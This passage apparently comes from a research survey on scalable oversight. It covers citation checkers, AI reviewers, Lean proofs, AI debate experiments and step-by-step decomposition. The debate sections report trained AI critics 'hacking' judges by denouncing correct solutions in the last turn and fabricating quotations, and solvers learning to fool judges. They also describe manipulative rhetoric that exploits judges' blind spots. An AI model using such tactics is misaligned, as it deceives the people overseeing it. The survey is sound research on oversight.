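RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as problematic ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart on this test. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the format of one family of conferences, which may have hurt its results. A single document contained 26 of the 33 problematic references, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with another sample.

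*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight checkers on a much larger scale. One test set mixed 3,586 sound references with 2,500 that the researchers had falsified, for instance by rewording a title or adding an author. The other mixed 2,889 sound references with 467 false ones from real manuscripts. The rates below come from the paper's published counts.

| Checker | Catch rate, falsified set | False alarm rate, falsified set | Catch rate, real manuscripts | False alarm rate, real manuscripts |
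|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Next | 51% | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67% | 26% | 20% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 11% | 18% | 11% |

The researchers' own system, also called CiteAudit, did best overall on both sets. The other results show the risk of relying on a single test. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the falsified set but flagged nearly half of the sound references in the other. GPTZero's commercial checker caught the same share of false references in both sets, which is part of Shi and colleagues' argument that the two sets give consistent results. That comparison leaves out GPTZero's false alarm rate, which rose from 17% to 47%. Shi and colleagues also found that general-purpose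 models do not reliably run a search when told to, so an overseer can't assume that a chatbot has looked a reference up.

As with an expert judging references by eye, most flags will be wrong when invented references are rare. If p is the share of references that are false, the share of flags that are right is

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

In the set from real manuscripts, p was 14%, and three quarters of CiteAudit's flags were right. If p were 0.39%, which is Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv, fewer than 7% of CiteAudit's flags would be right, assuming the same catch and false alarm rates. Fewer than 1% would be right with RefChecker's rates. The true shares would be somewhat higher, because these tools also catch real works cited with the wrong details, which the 0.39% leaves out.

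In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) did a similar calculation for 13 checkers, assuming that 2% of references are false. Only about 16% of the best checker's flags would be right, and it also missed more than half of the false references. A rule-based program combined with a language model did far better, catching 99% of the false references with a false alarm rate just under 4%. But the researchers had developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit. They also point out that the ranking depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a fabrication, and conferences have not agreed on this.

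Authors would feel the effect of even a low false alarm rate. If a paper has 50 sound references and each has a 5.2% chance of a false alarm, the chance that the checker flags none of them is

(1 − 0.052)^50 ≈ 0.07

More than nine in ten honest papers would therefore get at least one flag. Such a tool is still useful if someone looks up each flag before accusing anybody. In the earlier example, where one paper in a hundred contained an invented reference, checking every reference by hand took about 170 hours for each of those papers found, while looking up only CiteAudit's flags would take about nine. The checker wouldn't need to know the subject.

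Many false alarms come from treating a gap in a database as evidence of fabrication. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look references up, its catch rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. Suppose three databases each lack 10% of real works, independently of one another. A checker that flags anything missing from at least one database will flag 27% of real works, while one that flags only works missing from all three will flag 0.1%. In practice the second figure would be higher, because a small regional journal may well be missing from all three.

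*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes the same problem with court cases that are missing from CourtListener, a free database of US legal opinions. The AI system with the fewest false alarms on these cases tried to find the opinion itself after the search failed. A lawyer who knows which courts the database covers would have done the same, so some expertise is useful even for deciding whether a source exists. But a librarian could also know where to look without understanding the case.

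Neither *CiteAudit* nor *HALLMARK* tests whether a real reference supports the sentence that cites it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a collection of 6,350 expert-validated miscitations from 254 fields. Automated checking was nearly perfect when the cited work was freely accessible, but only 66% to 80% accurate when it was paywalled. AI can therefore do much of the reading if it has access to the text. Confirming the result still takes expertise, and the MedFabric annotators' trouble with passages of evidence suggests that even expertise may not be enough.

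### A second AI as reviewer or explainer

An AI reviewer can assess a whole piece of work, but the overseer then has to decide whether the assessment is any good. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that cosmetic changes can raise the scores AI reviewers give to scientific papers. They gave a language model a paper and an AI's review of it, had it rewrite the paper without improving the science, and sent the new version back to the AI reviewers. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Clearer writing may deserve a somewhat higher score, but here authors could get one without correcting any errors.

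The same study compared human and AI-written reviews of 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. An accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one in 82% of comparisons using human scores and 71% using AI scores. These figures are not a clean test of accuracy, because the people who decided which papers to accept saw the reviews and may have given more weight to those that seemed human.

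AI reviewers can also accept papers they have flagged as suspicious. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them, often after raising concerns about the papers' integrity. An overseer would have had to read the comments as well as the verdict to see these concerns, and then judge how serious they were.

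Other evidence is much more favourable to AI reviewers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the human reviews to be unusually good. This is compatible with the earlier results because a review can contain excellent criticism and still give a score that depends too much on style. Good criticism is also most useful to someone who can tell which points are correct and important. Baumann and colleagues report that people surveyed at the 2026 AAAI conference preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves.

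An AI can also explain why a claim is true or false. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 online workers check factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages retrieved by a search system. People with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving people explanations both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than people with the passages. Showing explanations alongside the passages was no better than showing the passages alone.

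The main finding has held up with newer models. In a 2026 dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, wrong explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy more than right ones improved it. Even exactly right explanations did not significantly help Python programmers judge AI-written assertions.

Showing people arguments for both possible answers had mixed results in the other experiment in *Confirmation bias*. In it, 192 people each answered four specialist questions and could question GPT-3.5 but not consult any outside source. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This group was more accurate than the other when the model was wrong, but its overall accuracy did not improve significantly more.

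The model was initially wrong on one of each participant's four questions, and participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive. Participants had no independent source to check such a model's answers against, and more explanations from the same model would not have given them one.

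### Checking a proof

With a proof checker, an overseer can confirm that a proof is valid without following it or trusting whoever wrote it. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. It rejects a proof with a gap in it, however convincing the argument sounds. Lean can also list the assumptions a finished proof rests on, so a reader can see whether the author has simply assumed the difficult part.

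On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas, and comes down to a comparison of two of them. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, they are

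determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both formulas have one term for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, so the number of terms quickly becomes enormous. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The new proofs show that no such shortcut exists for the permanent.

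Lean guarantees that each proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means VP ≠ VNP. For example, a formal definition of "computation" might allow addition, multiplication and positive constants but accidentally leave out negative numbers. The theorem would look almost the same, and Lean would accept a valid proof of it, but it would be a much weaker result, which Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982.

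A specialist could expose this slip by trying to prove, from the same definitions, that the determinant is easy to compute. The attempt would fail because the determinant can't be computed at all without negative numbers. Someone who didn't know the field would be unlikely to think of that test. Checking a statement and its definitions resembles judging whether an assertion describes a program correctly, which the Python programmers did poorly even for short functions. Still, the statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so Lean greatly reduces the expert's work.

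These cases suggest that a tool can replace the overseer's knowledge when a record or a calculation settles the question, such as whether a paper exists or whether one line of a proof follows from another. The overseer still needs expertise to decide whether that was the right question and what its answer implies for the claim they have to accept or reject. A search engine can be used on almost any claim but leaves most of these judgments to the overseer. Lean leaves very few of them, but it works only on claims that someone has first stated exactly, which also takes expertise.

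## Does hearing two AIs debate help a judge who lacks the knowledge?

People who don't know a subject judge claims about it somewhat more accurately after hearing two AIs debate them, but in the main recent experiments they were still wrong 30% to 42% of the time. Debate seems to help most when one AI can point to something the judge can check.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers, taking turns to defend their own case and attack the other's. The judge, a person or weaker AI who knows less than the debaters, picks the winner. One side's gain is the other side's loss, and training adjusts the AIs to win more often. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) notes that many people in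 AI safety know of debate but don't realise it is a training method. Many experiments have tested only the judging, using AIs that had not been trained to debate.

A debate can help by narrowing a hard question to one the judge can answer. Only 10% of programmers recognised that the assertion about the function `common` was wrong. The assertion fails only when the first list repeats a value. Suppose one AI defends it and another replies that it fails for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. The judge then only has to check that case, to which the defender has no good answer.

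The proposal rests on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Let t be the chance that the judge sides with the debater who has the right answer. With a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, that debater's average reward is

t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1

Training therefore favours honesty only if t is above one half. When one answer is right and the other wrong, t is the judge's accuracy, so a judge who is right 58% of the time gives the honest side an average reward of 0.16. Irving and colleagues hope debate will reveal errors that training on approval leaves hidden, because a second AI gains by pointing them out.

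Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge can question it. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback. It is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always believes the consultant gets only 50% of answers right, while current chatbots answer most questions correctly. Debate could therefore beat consultancy and still be less accurate than accepting a chatbot's own answer.

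### Early experiments with a hidden story

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the early results as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about the stories in QuALITY. Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge but let the debaters read it. Judges then did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4.

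*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between AIs can help a judge who lacks the knowledge. Two AIs that could read a story argued simultaneously for different answers over several rounds, and the strongest debaters picked each argument from 16 drafts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in that study, who never saw the story, reached up to 88% accuracy. Also in 2024, a team led by Kenton tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

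The hidden text probably explains much of the difference. If a passage in the story settles the question, the honest debater can quote it, and in these experiments the judge knows that the quotation is real. Suppose that such a passage reaches the judge on a share x of the questions and the judge guesses on the rest. Accuracy is then

x + (1 − x)/2

and 88% corresponds to an x of 0.76. A judge who already has the text learns little from a quotation, and Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage does shrink when the passage is visible. The hidden-story experiments therefore show that people can use decisive evidence when someone hands it to them. They say much less about whether debate helps people follow reasoning that is beyond them.

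Certified quotations also protect the judge from fabrications, because a dishonest debater can quote selectively but can't invent a passage. Outside such experiments, the two sides may cite different sources, and the judge has to decide which sources exist and which to believe.

### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people who already had opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged claims as true or false before and after an exchange with AI. The right answers to the 121 claims came from scientific papers. One claim compared how well homemade cloth masks and surgical masks block particles carrying bacteria and viruses, so someone could know that masks help and still get it wrong.

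GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played both debaters and the consultant. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions in each of the three rounds. The table shows the judges' accuracy over 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
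| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. According to the paper's text, the smaller difference may be due to chance (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. Sceptics started only two to four points behind mainstream judges, so people's general views about the pandemic had little to do with how well they judged specific claims.

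Debate was particularly good at keeping judges from abandoning a right answer. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started out right kept their answer only 39.5% of the time.

The published breakdown also shows how well judges told good consultants from bad ones. They ended up agreeing with about 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. In terms of catching errors, that is a catch rate of 37% and a false alarm rate of 16%. If a consultant were right on a share a of claims and the judges responded in the same way, their accuracy would be

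0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

When a is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70.1% that judges achieved with debate, so a fairly reliable adviser arguing alone would have led these judges to more correct verdicts. But they would have rejected only 37% of its errors, whereas in a debate they rejected the wrong side 70% of the time. Debate is therefore better for catching errors, but perhaps not for getting the right answer as often as possible.

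Judges' confidence remained a poor guide to their accuracy. On the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes (lower is better), judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25.

### Judges facing unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and computers capable of a billion billion calculations a second. They wrote a true and a false statement about each of 100 subtopics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each in three turns of up to 100 words. Across all conditions, 507 people each judged only one exchange, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

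In every condition, about half the judges held a correct general belief about the topic and half held a false one. A judge with a false belief might think, for example, that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft. This balance lets researchers count how often debate corrects a mistaken judge and how often it misleads one who was right. It also makes it unlikely that a high final score merely reflects what judges already knew.

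| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = .028), but it probably overstates the benefit because this group's first answers were worse than guessing. Every other group started close to 50%, and the researchers had balanced the judges' general beliefs. Of the 92 judges in this group, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did after the debate. With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval around the final 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, so this group's result alone doesn't establish that judges did better than chance after the debate. The result also isn't clearly better than the final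 result for consultancy.

Three of the groups read a debate and then answered the same question again before any discussion. Their pooled accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is a fairer estimate and clearly above chance. Under a simple model in which people either know the deciding fact or guess, 59% accuracy means they knew it for about one question in six. That is an improvement over knowing next to nothing, but an overseer who is wrong on 41% of such questions is a weak safeguard.

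Judges' confidence was some guide to which verdicts to trust. In a pool of debate judges who were right 61% of the time overall, those who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the pool.

Some of the remaining mistakes may come from errors in the test. No domain expert checked the statements, and at least one that the study treats as false is partly true. The statement is that the United States put public money into supersonic airliners in the 1970s before giving up on them. The government did fund one until Congress ended the funding in 1971, so a judge who knew this history would have had good reason to give the answer the study counts as wrong.

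The results of the two human studies are hard to combine because their debates were set up differently. Rahman and colleagues' debaters had sources to cite and answered the judges' questions, while Carro and colleagues' debaters relied on the model's internal knowledge and the judges could read the debate but not ask questions. These differences may have contributed to the gap in final accuracy, and the COVID-19 judges' higher starting accuracy may have too.

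### Panels and shared blind spots

Combining several judges' verdicts raised accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues weighted each judge's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With an ordinary majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. These figures come from a reanalysis of judges in the other conditions. They are consistent with about 72 group verdicts, which would put the margin of error on 65.3% at about 11 points either way.

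Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the improvement. If three judges are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

For p = 0.61, the formula gives 0.66. When p is below one half, it gives a value lower than p, which explains why the votes taken before the debate were less accurate than the individual answers. Some of the nearly 20-point rise therefore comes from voting having lowered the starting accuracy. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

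Real judges tend to find the same bad arguments convincing, so their errors are not independent. A debater who learns this can win by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. Juries help when their members' errors are mostly unrelated, but they can amplify shared errors.

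To illustrate both effects, suppose each judge is right 30% of the time on questions that involve a shared blind spot and 70% of the time on all others.

| Questions that touch the blind spot | One judge | Panel of three | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 61% | 70% |
| 60% | 46% | 44% | 40% |

In the first row, adding judges helps, but no panel can do better than 70%. In the second row, the debaters have found ways to bring the blind spot into more questions, and each added judge makes the verdict less reliable. Adding judges with different training might help more than adding judges with the same training, since they are less likely to be fooled by the same thing.

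Experiments with panels of AI judges are consistent with this. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of the same model discuss a debate they were judging, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges were based on different models and given different personas. In the panels of identical models, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong.

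### Rhetoric and the order of speaking

Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about four detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. The judges hadn't read the stories, and the researchers told the debaters to stick to the facts in them. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style. It repeated an early framing of the case, argued at greater length, used logical fallacies or put its points in technical language.

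These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. Switching the manipulation from one side to the other would therefore change either side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was individually statistically significant.

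The experiment made manipulation easier than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues rewrote the manipulated side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not object to a fallacy or point out meaningless jargon. They also kept only rewrites that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been legitimate persuasion. On the other hand, an AI trained to win could find more effective tricks than the four that the researchers took from the literature.

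Even without allowing for manipulation, the judges did poorly. They were right about 52% of the time on average: 63% when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, which may be correct. But each order was used with a different pair of stories, so the evidence in the second pair could instead have made the innocent suspect look guiltier.

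Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side had used the manipulative style. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, but they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may more readily find fault with a side they have already rejected. Among people who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Instructing judges to look for such evidence might help, but nobody has tested that here.

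### When a critic helps an AI judge

With an AI judge, researchers can see more precisely when a debate works. Elasky and colleagues paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it acted as critic. The critic was free to agree, unlike the debaters in most earlier studies. The consultancy was also fairer than usual, because the single AI defended its own solution instead of one researchers had assigned.

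Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. On programming problems, adding a second AI adviser that wasn't a critic did not produce the same gain, so the improvement there came from having a critic and not just from using more computation.

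In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For instance, if the critic claimed that a program failed on a particular input, the judge would work through that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's comments instead of testing them. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic present. A second opinion can evidently make a judge less careful, much as an AI's suggestion did with radiologists.

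The study covers only five pairings, so these conditions are more a plausible explanation than an established rule. Neither condition was met in the unsuccessful pairings, so the study can't show what happens when the critic is better but the judge doesn't check, or when the judge checks but the critic isn't better. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by the same researchers that adds mathematics problems, describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

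A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate. An overseer who wants to check one answer may therefore gain almost as much from asking an independent AI for its best objection as from arranging a full debate, and would spend less time reading.

Carro and colleagues' AI judges also had uneven results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps when it supplies missing information, and the larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training data. A judge who already knows the answer has little to gain from a debate and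 can still be talked out of it.

### Training AIs to debate

Training gives debaters many chances to learn what persuades a judge. An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), found that training language models to win made the judge more accurate. More recent experiments have used stronger models and measured the side effects of this training.

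Wells and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as judge. The solutions became more accurate during training, and more so than with consultancy. But the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, even correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that a solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

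The solver nevertheless kept improving, apparently because the judge was still more likely to accept a better solution. Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, since the critic gained only when the judge rejected the solution, and the critic always spoke last. They report only one run of each set-up, so a repeat might give different results.

Kenton and colleagues obtained a better result in their 2026 study with harder problems and a limit on the length of critiques. In their training without a critic, the solver had learned to fool the judge and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed close to its peak. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

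(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The two-point gain matters less than the stability, since developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The length limit was essential because the judge favoured longer critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters are likely to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

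The game's rewards seem to affect the models' behavior more than their prompts do. In one version of the prompt, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned no reward. Similarly, a solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly.

When the judge was weakened so that it could seldom solve the problems itself, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The judge often believed it, though it could have checked the quotations against the text in front of it. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* that additional rounds reduced judge hacking. Rebuttals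 may therefore be worthwhile during training, even though they added almost nothing when Elasky and colleagues asked for single verdicts from models that had not been trained against the judge.

It is less clear whether the critic also needs training. Gould and colleagues found that improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, using a fixed critic was no better than using none. Gould and colleagues selected the best of many attempts by unchanged models, which probably exploits a critic's weaknesses less than training does.

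All of these 2026 training experiments used an AI judge and problems whose answers a program could check. It is unknown whether people would resist trained debaters better or worse than AI judges do. The debaters behind Carro and colleagues' 59% and Liu and colleagues' 52% had never practised on human judges, and practice could make them more informative or more misleading.

### When debate can replace knowledge

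An objection is most useful when the judge can test it without knowing the subject. With the web applications that Jost and colleagues studied, for example, an AI critic could point out that the code doesn't check whether a logged-in user intended a request, and describe an attack that exploits this. A developer who had never heard of the problem could then try the attack to see whether the critic was right.

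Debate is much less suited to the altered medical findings in MedFabric. If one AI says that the threshold in a study was 50 units and the other says 60, the judge can't tell who is right from their arguments alone, and needs the study itself or a quotation that someone else has verified. Debate could still help by drawing attention to the disputed number, since a reader who knows exactly what to look up is less likely to overlook it.

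Some objections take expertise to understand. One AI might say that a formal proof of VP ≠ VNP is worthless because its definition of computation leaves out negative numbers. The judge can confirm the omission, but has to know something about the problem to see why it matters. The other AI can reply that the omission is a harmless convention, and a layperson may find that reply just as convincing.

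Debate also requires one of the debaters to raise the right objection. In experiments with assigned answers, one debater always defends the truth. In ordinary use, two copies of the same model may share a misconception, and then neither will challenge it. When Elasky and colleagues' critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions instead of inventing faults in right ones. A judge who takes the critic's agreement as confirmation would be misled in those cases, so it may be worth using a critic from a different developer or one with access to different sources.

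The judge has to do the checking, too. A judge who goes by the tone, length or confidence of the two speeches is open to every trick the critics learned in training. Running the test or finding the quotation makes the judge much harder to fool, but this is realistic only when the dispute comes down to a few points. A dishonest AI can build an argument so long that even an honest opponent can't find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras try to solve this problem by changing the rules of debate in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*.

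## Can a non-expert check the work one step at a time?

Someone who doesn't know enough to judge a long piece of work as a whole may still know enough to judge its parts. For example, a person who couldn't audit a company's accounts can still check whether an invoice matches a payment. Decomposition means splitting a task or argument into parts, having people check each one separately, and combining their verdicts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls decomposition a core strategy for scalable oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether such proposals work for research tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

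In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a training method that builds answers to hard questions out of answers to easier ones. In 2021, Wu and colleagues used a similar idea to train a model to summarise books. The model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so people could judge its work after reading far less than the whole book. However, breaking a task into smaller ones doesn't necessarily reduce how much the judges need to know about the subject.

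### Judges who saw one step each

The research organisation Ought (2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews to test whether people could evaluate an argument if each of them saw only one step. Someone who had read a whole review made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then argued for it with subclaims and short quotations. Another reader added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then estimated how likely a single step was to hold, without seeing the review or the other steps. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

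Judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. When judges saw the steps, the method rejected 24 of 25 false claims (96%) but also 14 of 24 true ones (58%). This result is flattering because the researchers chose the settings for combining judgments after seeing the data. With more ordinary settings, the method caught about two thirds of the false claims and rejected half of the true ones.

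Under the ordinary settings, the method accepted nine false claims. The main reasons were that judges overlooked the absence of some key evidence (eight claims) and that individual steps were too complex to judge easily (eight, mostly the same ones). One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer was excited about the politics spreading. In fact, the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing reader could reply only with quotations, so could not point out this gap directly.

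These judges lacked the text of the review rather than training in a subject, so the experiment is better evidence about missing information than about missing expertise.

### Steps laid out for people outside the field

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu asked ten professionals in marketing, sales and business development to find flaws in eight AI analyses of a fictional TV company's sales data. None had worked in programming or data science. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, wrote and ran the code, then described its methods and results in plain English. Participants saw only the description. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

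Participants did not find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. Their knowledge of marketing didn't reliably help. Most did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. They noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. For instance, when the AI suggested new variables for predicting sales, nobody named one that it should have included.

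Virk and Liu suspected that participants overlooked the AI's decisions because the decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs. In a second survey, 18 new participants saw the methods as separate steps, and half of the tasks also listed two alternatives to each step. The new layout substantially improved detection of only one flaw. The AI had to find the effect of the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed this in the original paragraphs, eight of nine noticed it in the steps, and four of nine noticed it in the steps with alternatives.

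Even the improvement from five of ten to eight of nine could be chance (p = .14 on Fisher's exact test). The second survey also used newly generated AI answers, so the layout was not the only difference. If the improvement is real, it is easy to explain, because a reader can catch this flaw by comparing the request with what the AI did. Other steps are hard to judge even when they are clearly presented. For example, the AI used 80% of the data to train a model and 20% to test it, which is common practice, but one participant in the first survey objected that the test portion should be the larger one.

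Many of the alternatives were technical, such as a different kind of regression. On three tasks, people who saw the alternatives found fewer flaws than people who saw only the steps. On four other tasks they found more, though the alternatives had little to do with the flaws they found. Perhaps seeing any alternative reminded them that the AI had made a choice.

Numbering the steps does little to reveal a missing one. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people find omissions harder to spot than contradictions or fabricated content. AI verifiers also struggled with omissions, catching 30% to 68% of them, depending on the model, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. One possible remedy is a prompt in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) that has a model rewrite its answer with one calculation, fact or deduction per step, including any steps it had skipped. But the prompt also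 forbids new reasoning, so the rewritten answer would still lack any consideration, such as holidays, that the model had never taken into account.

A checklist of common errors can prompt people to look for what an answer leaves out. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, tested one with ten scientists and engineers who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each judged an AI's answers to questions about their own papers. They first commented freely, then went through the checklist, whose questions were based on errors the research team had found in earlier answers.

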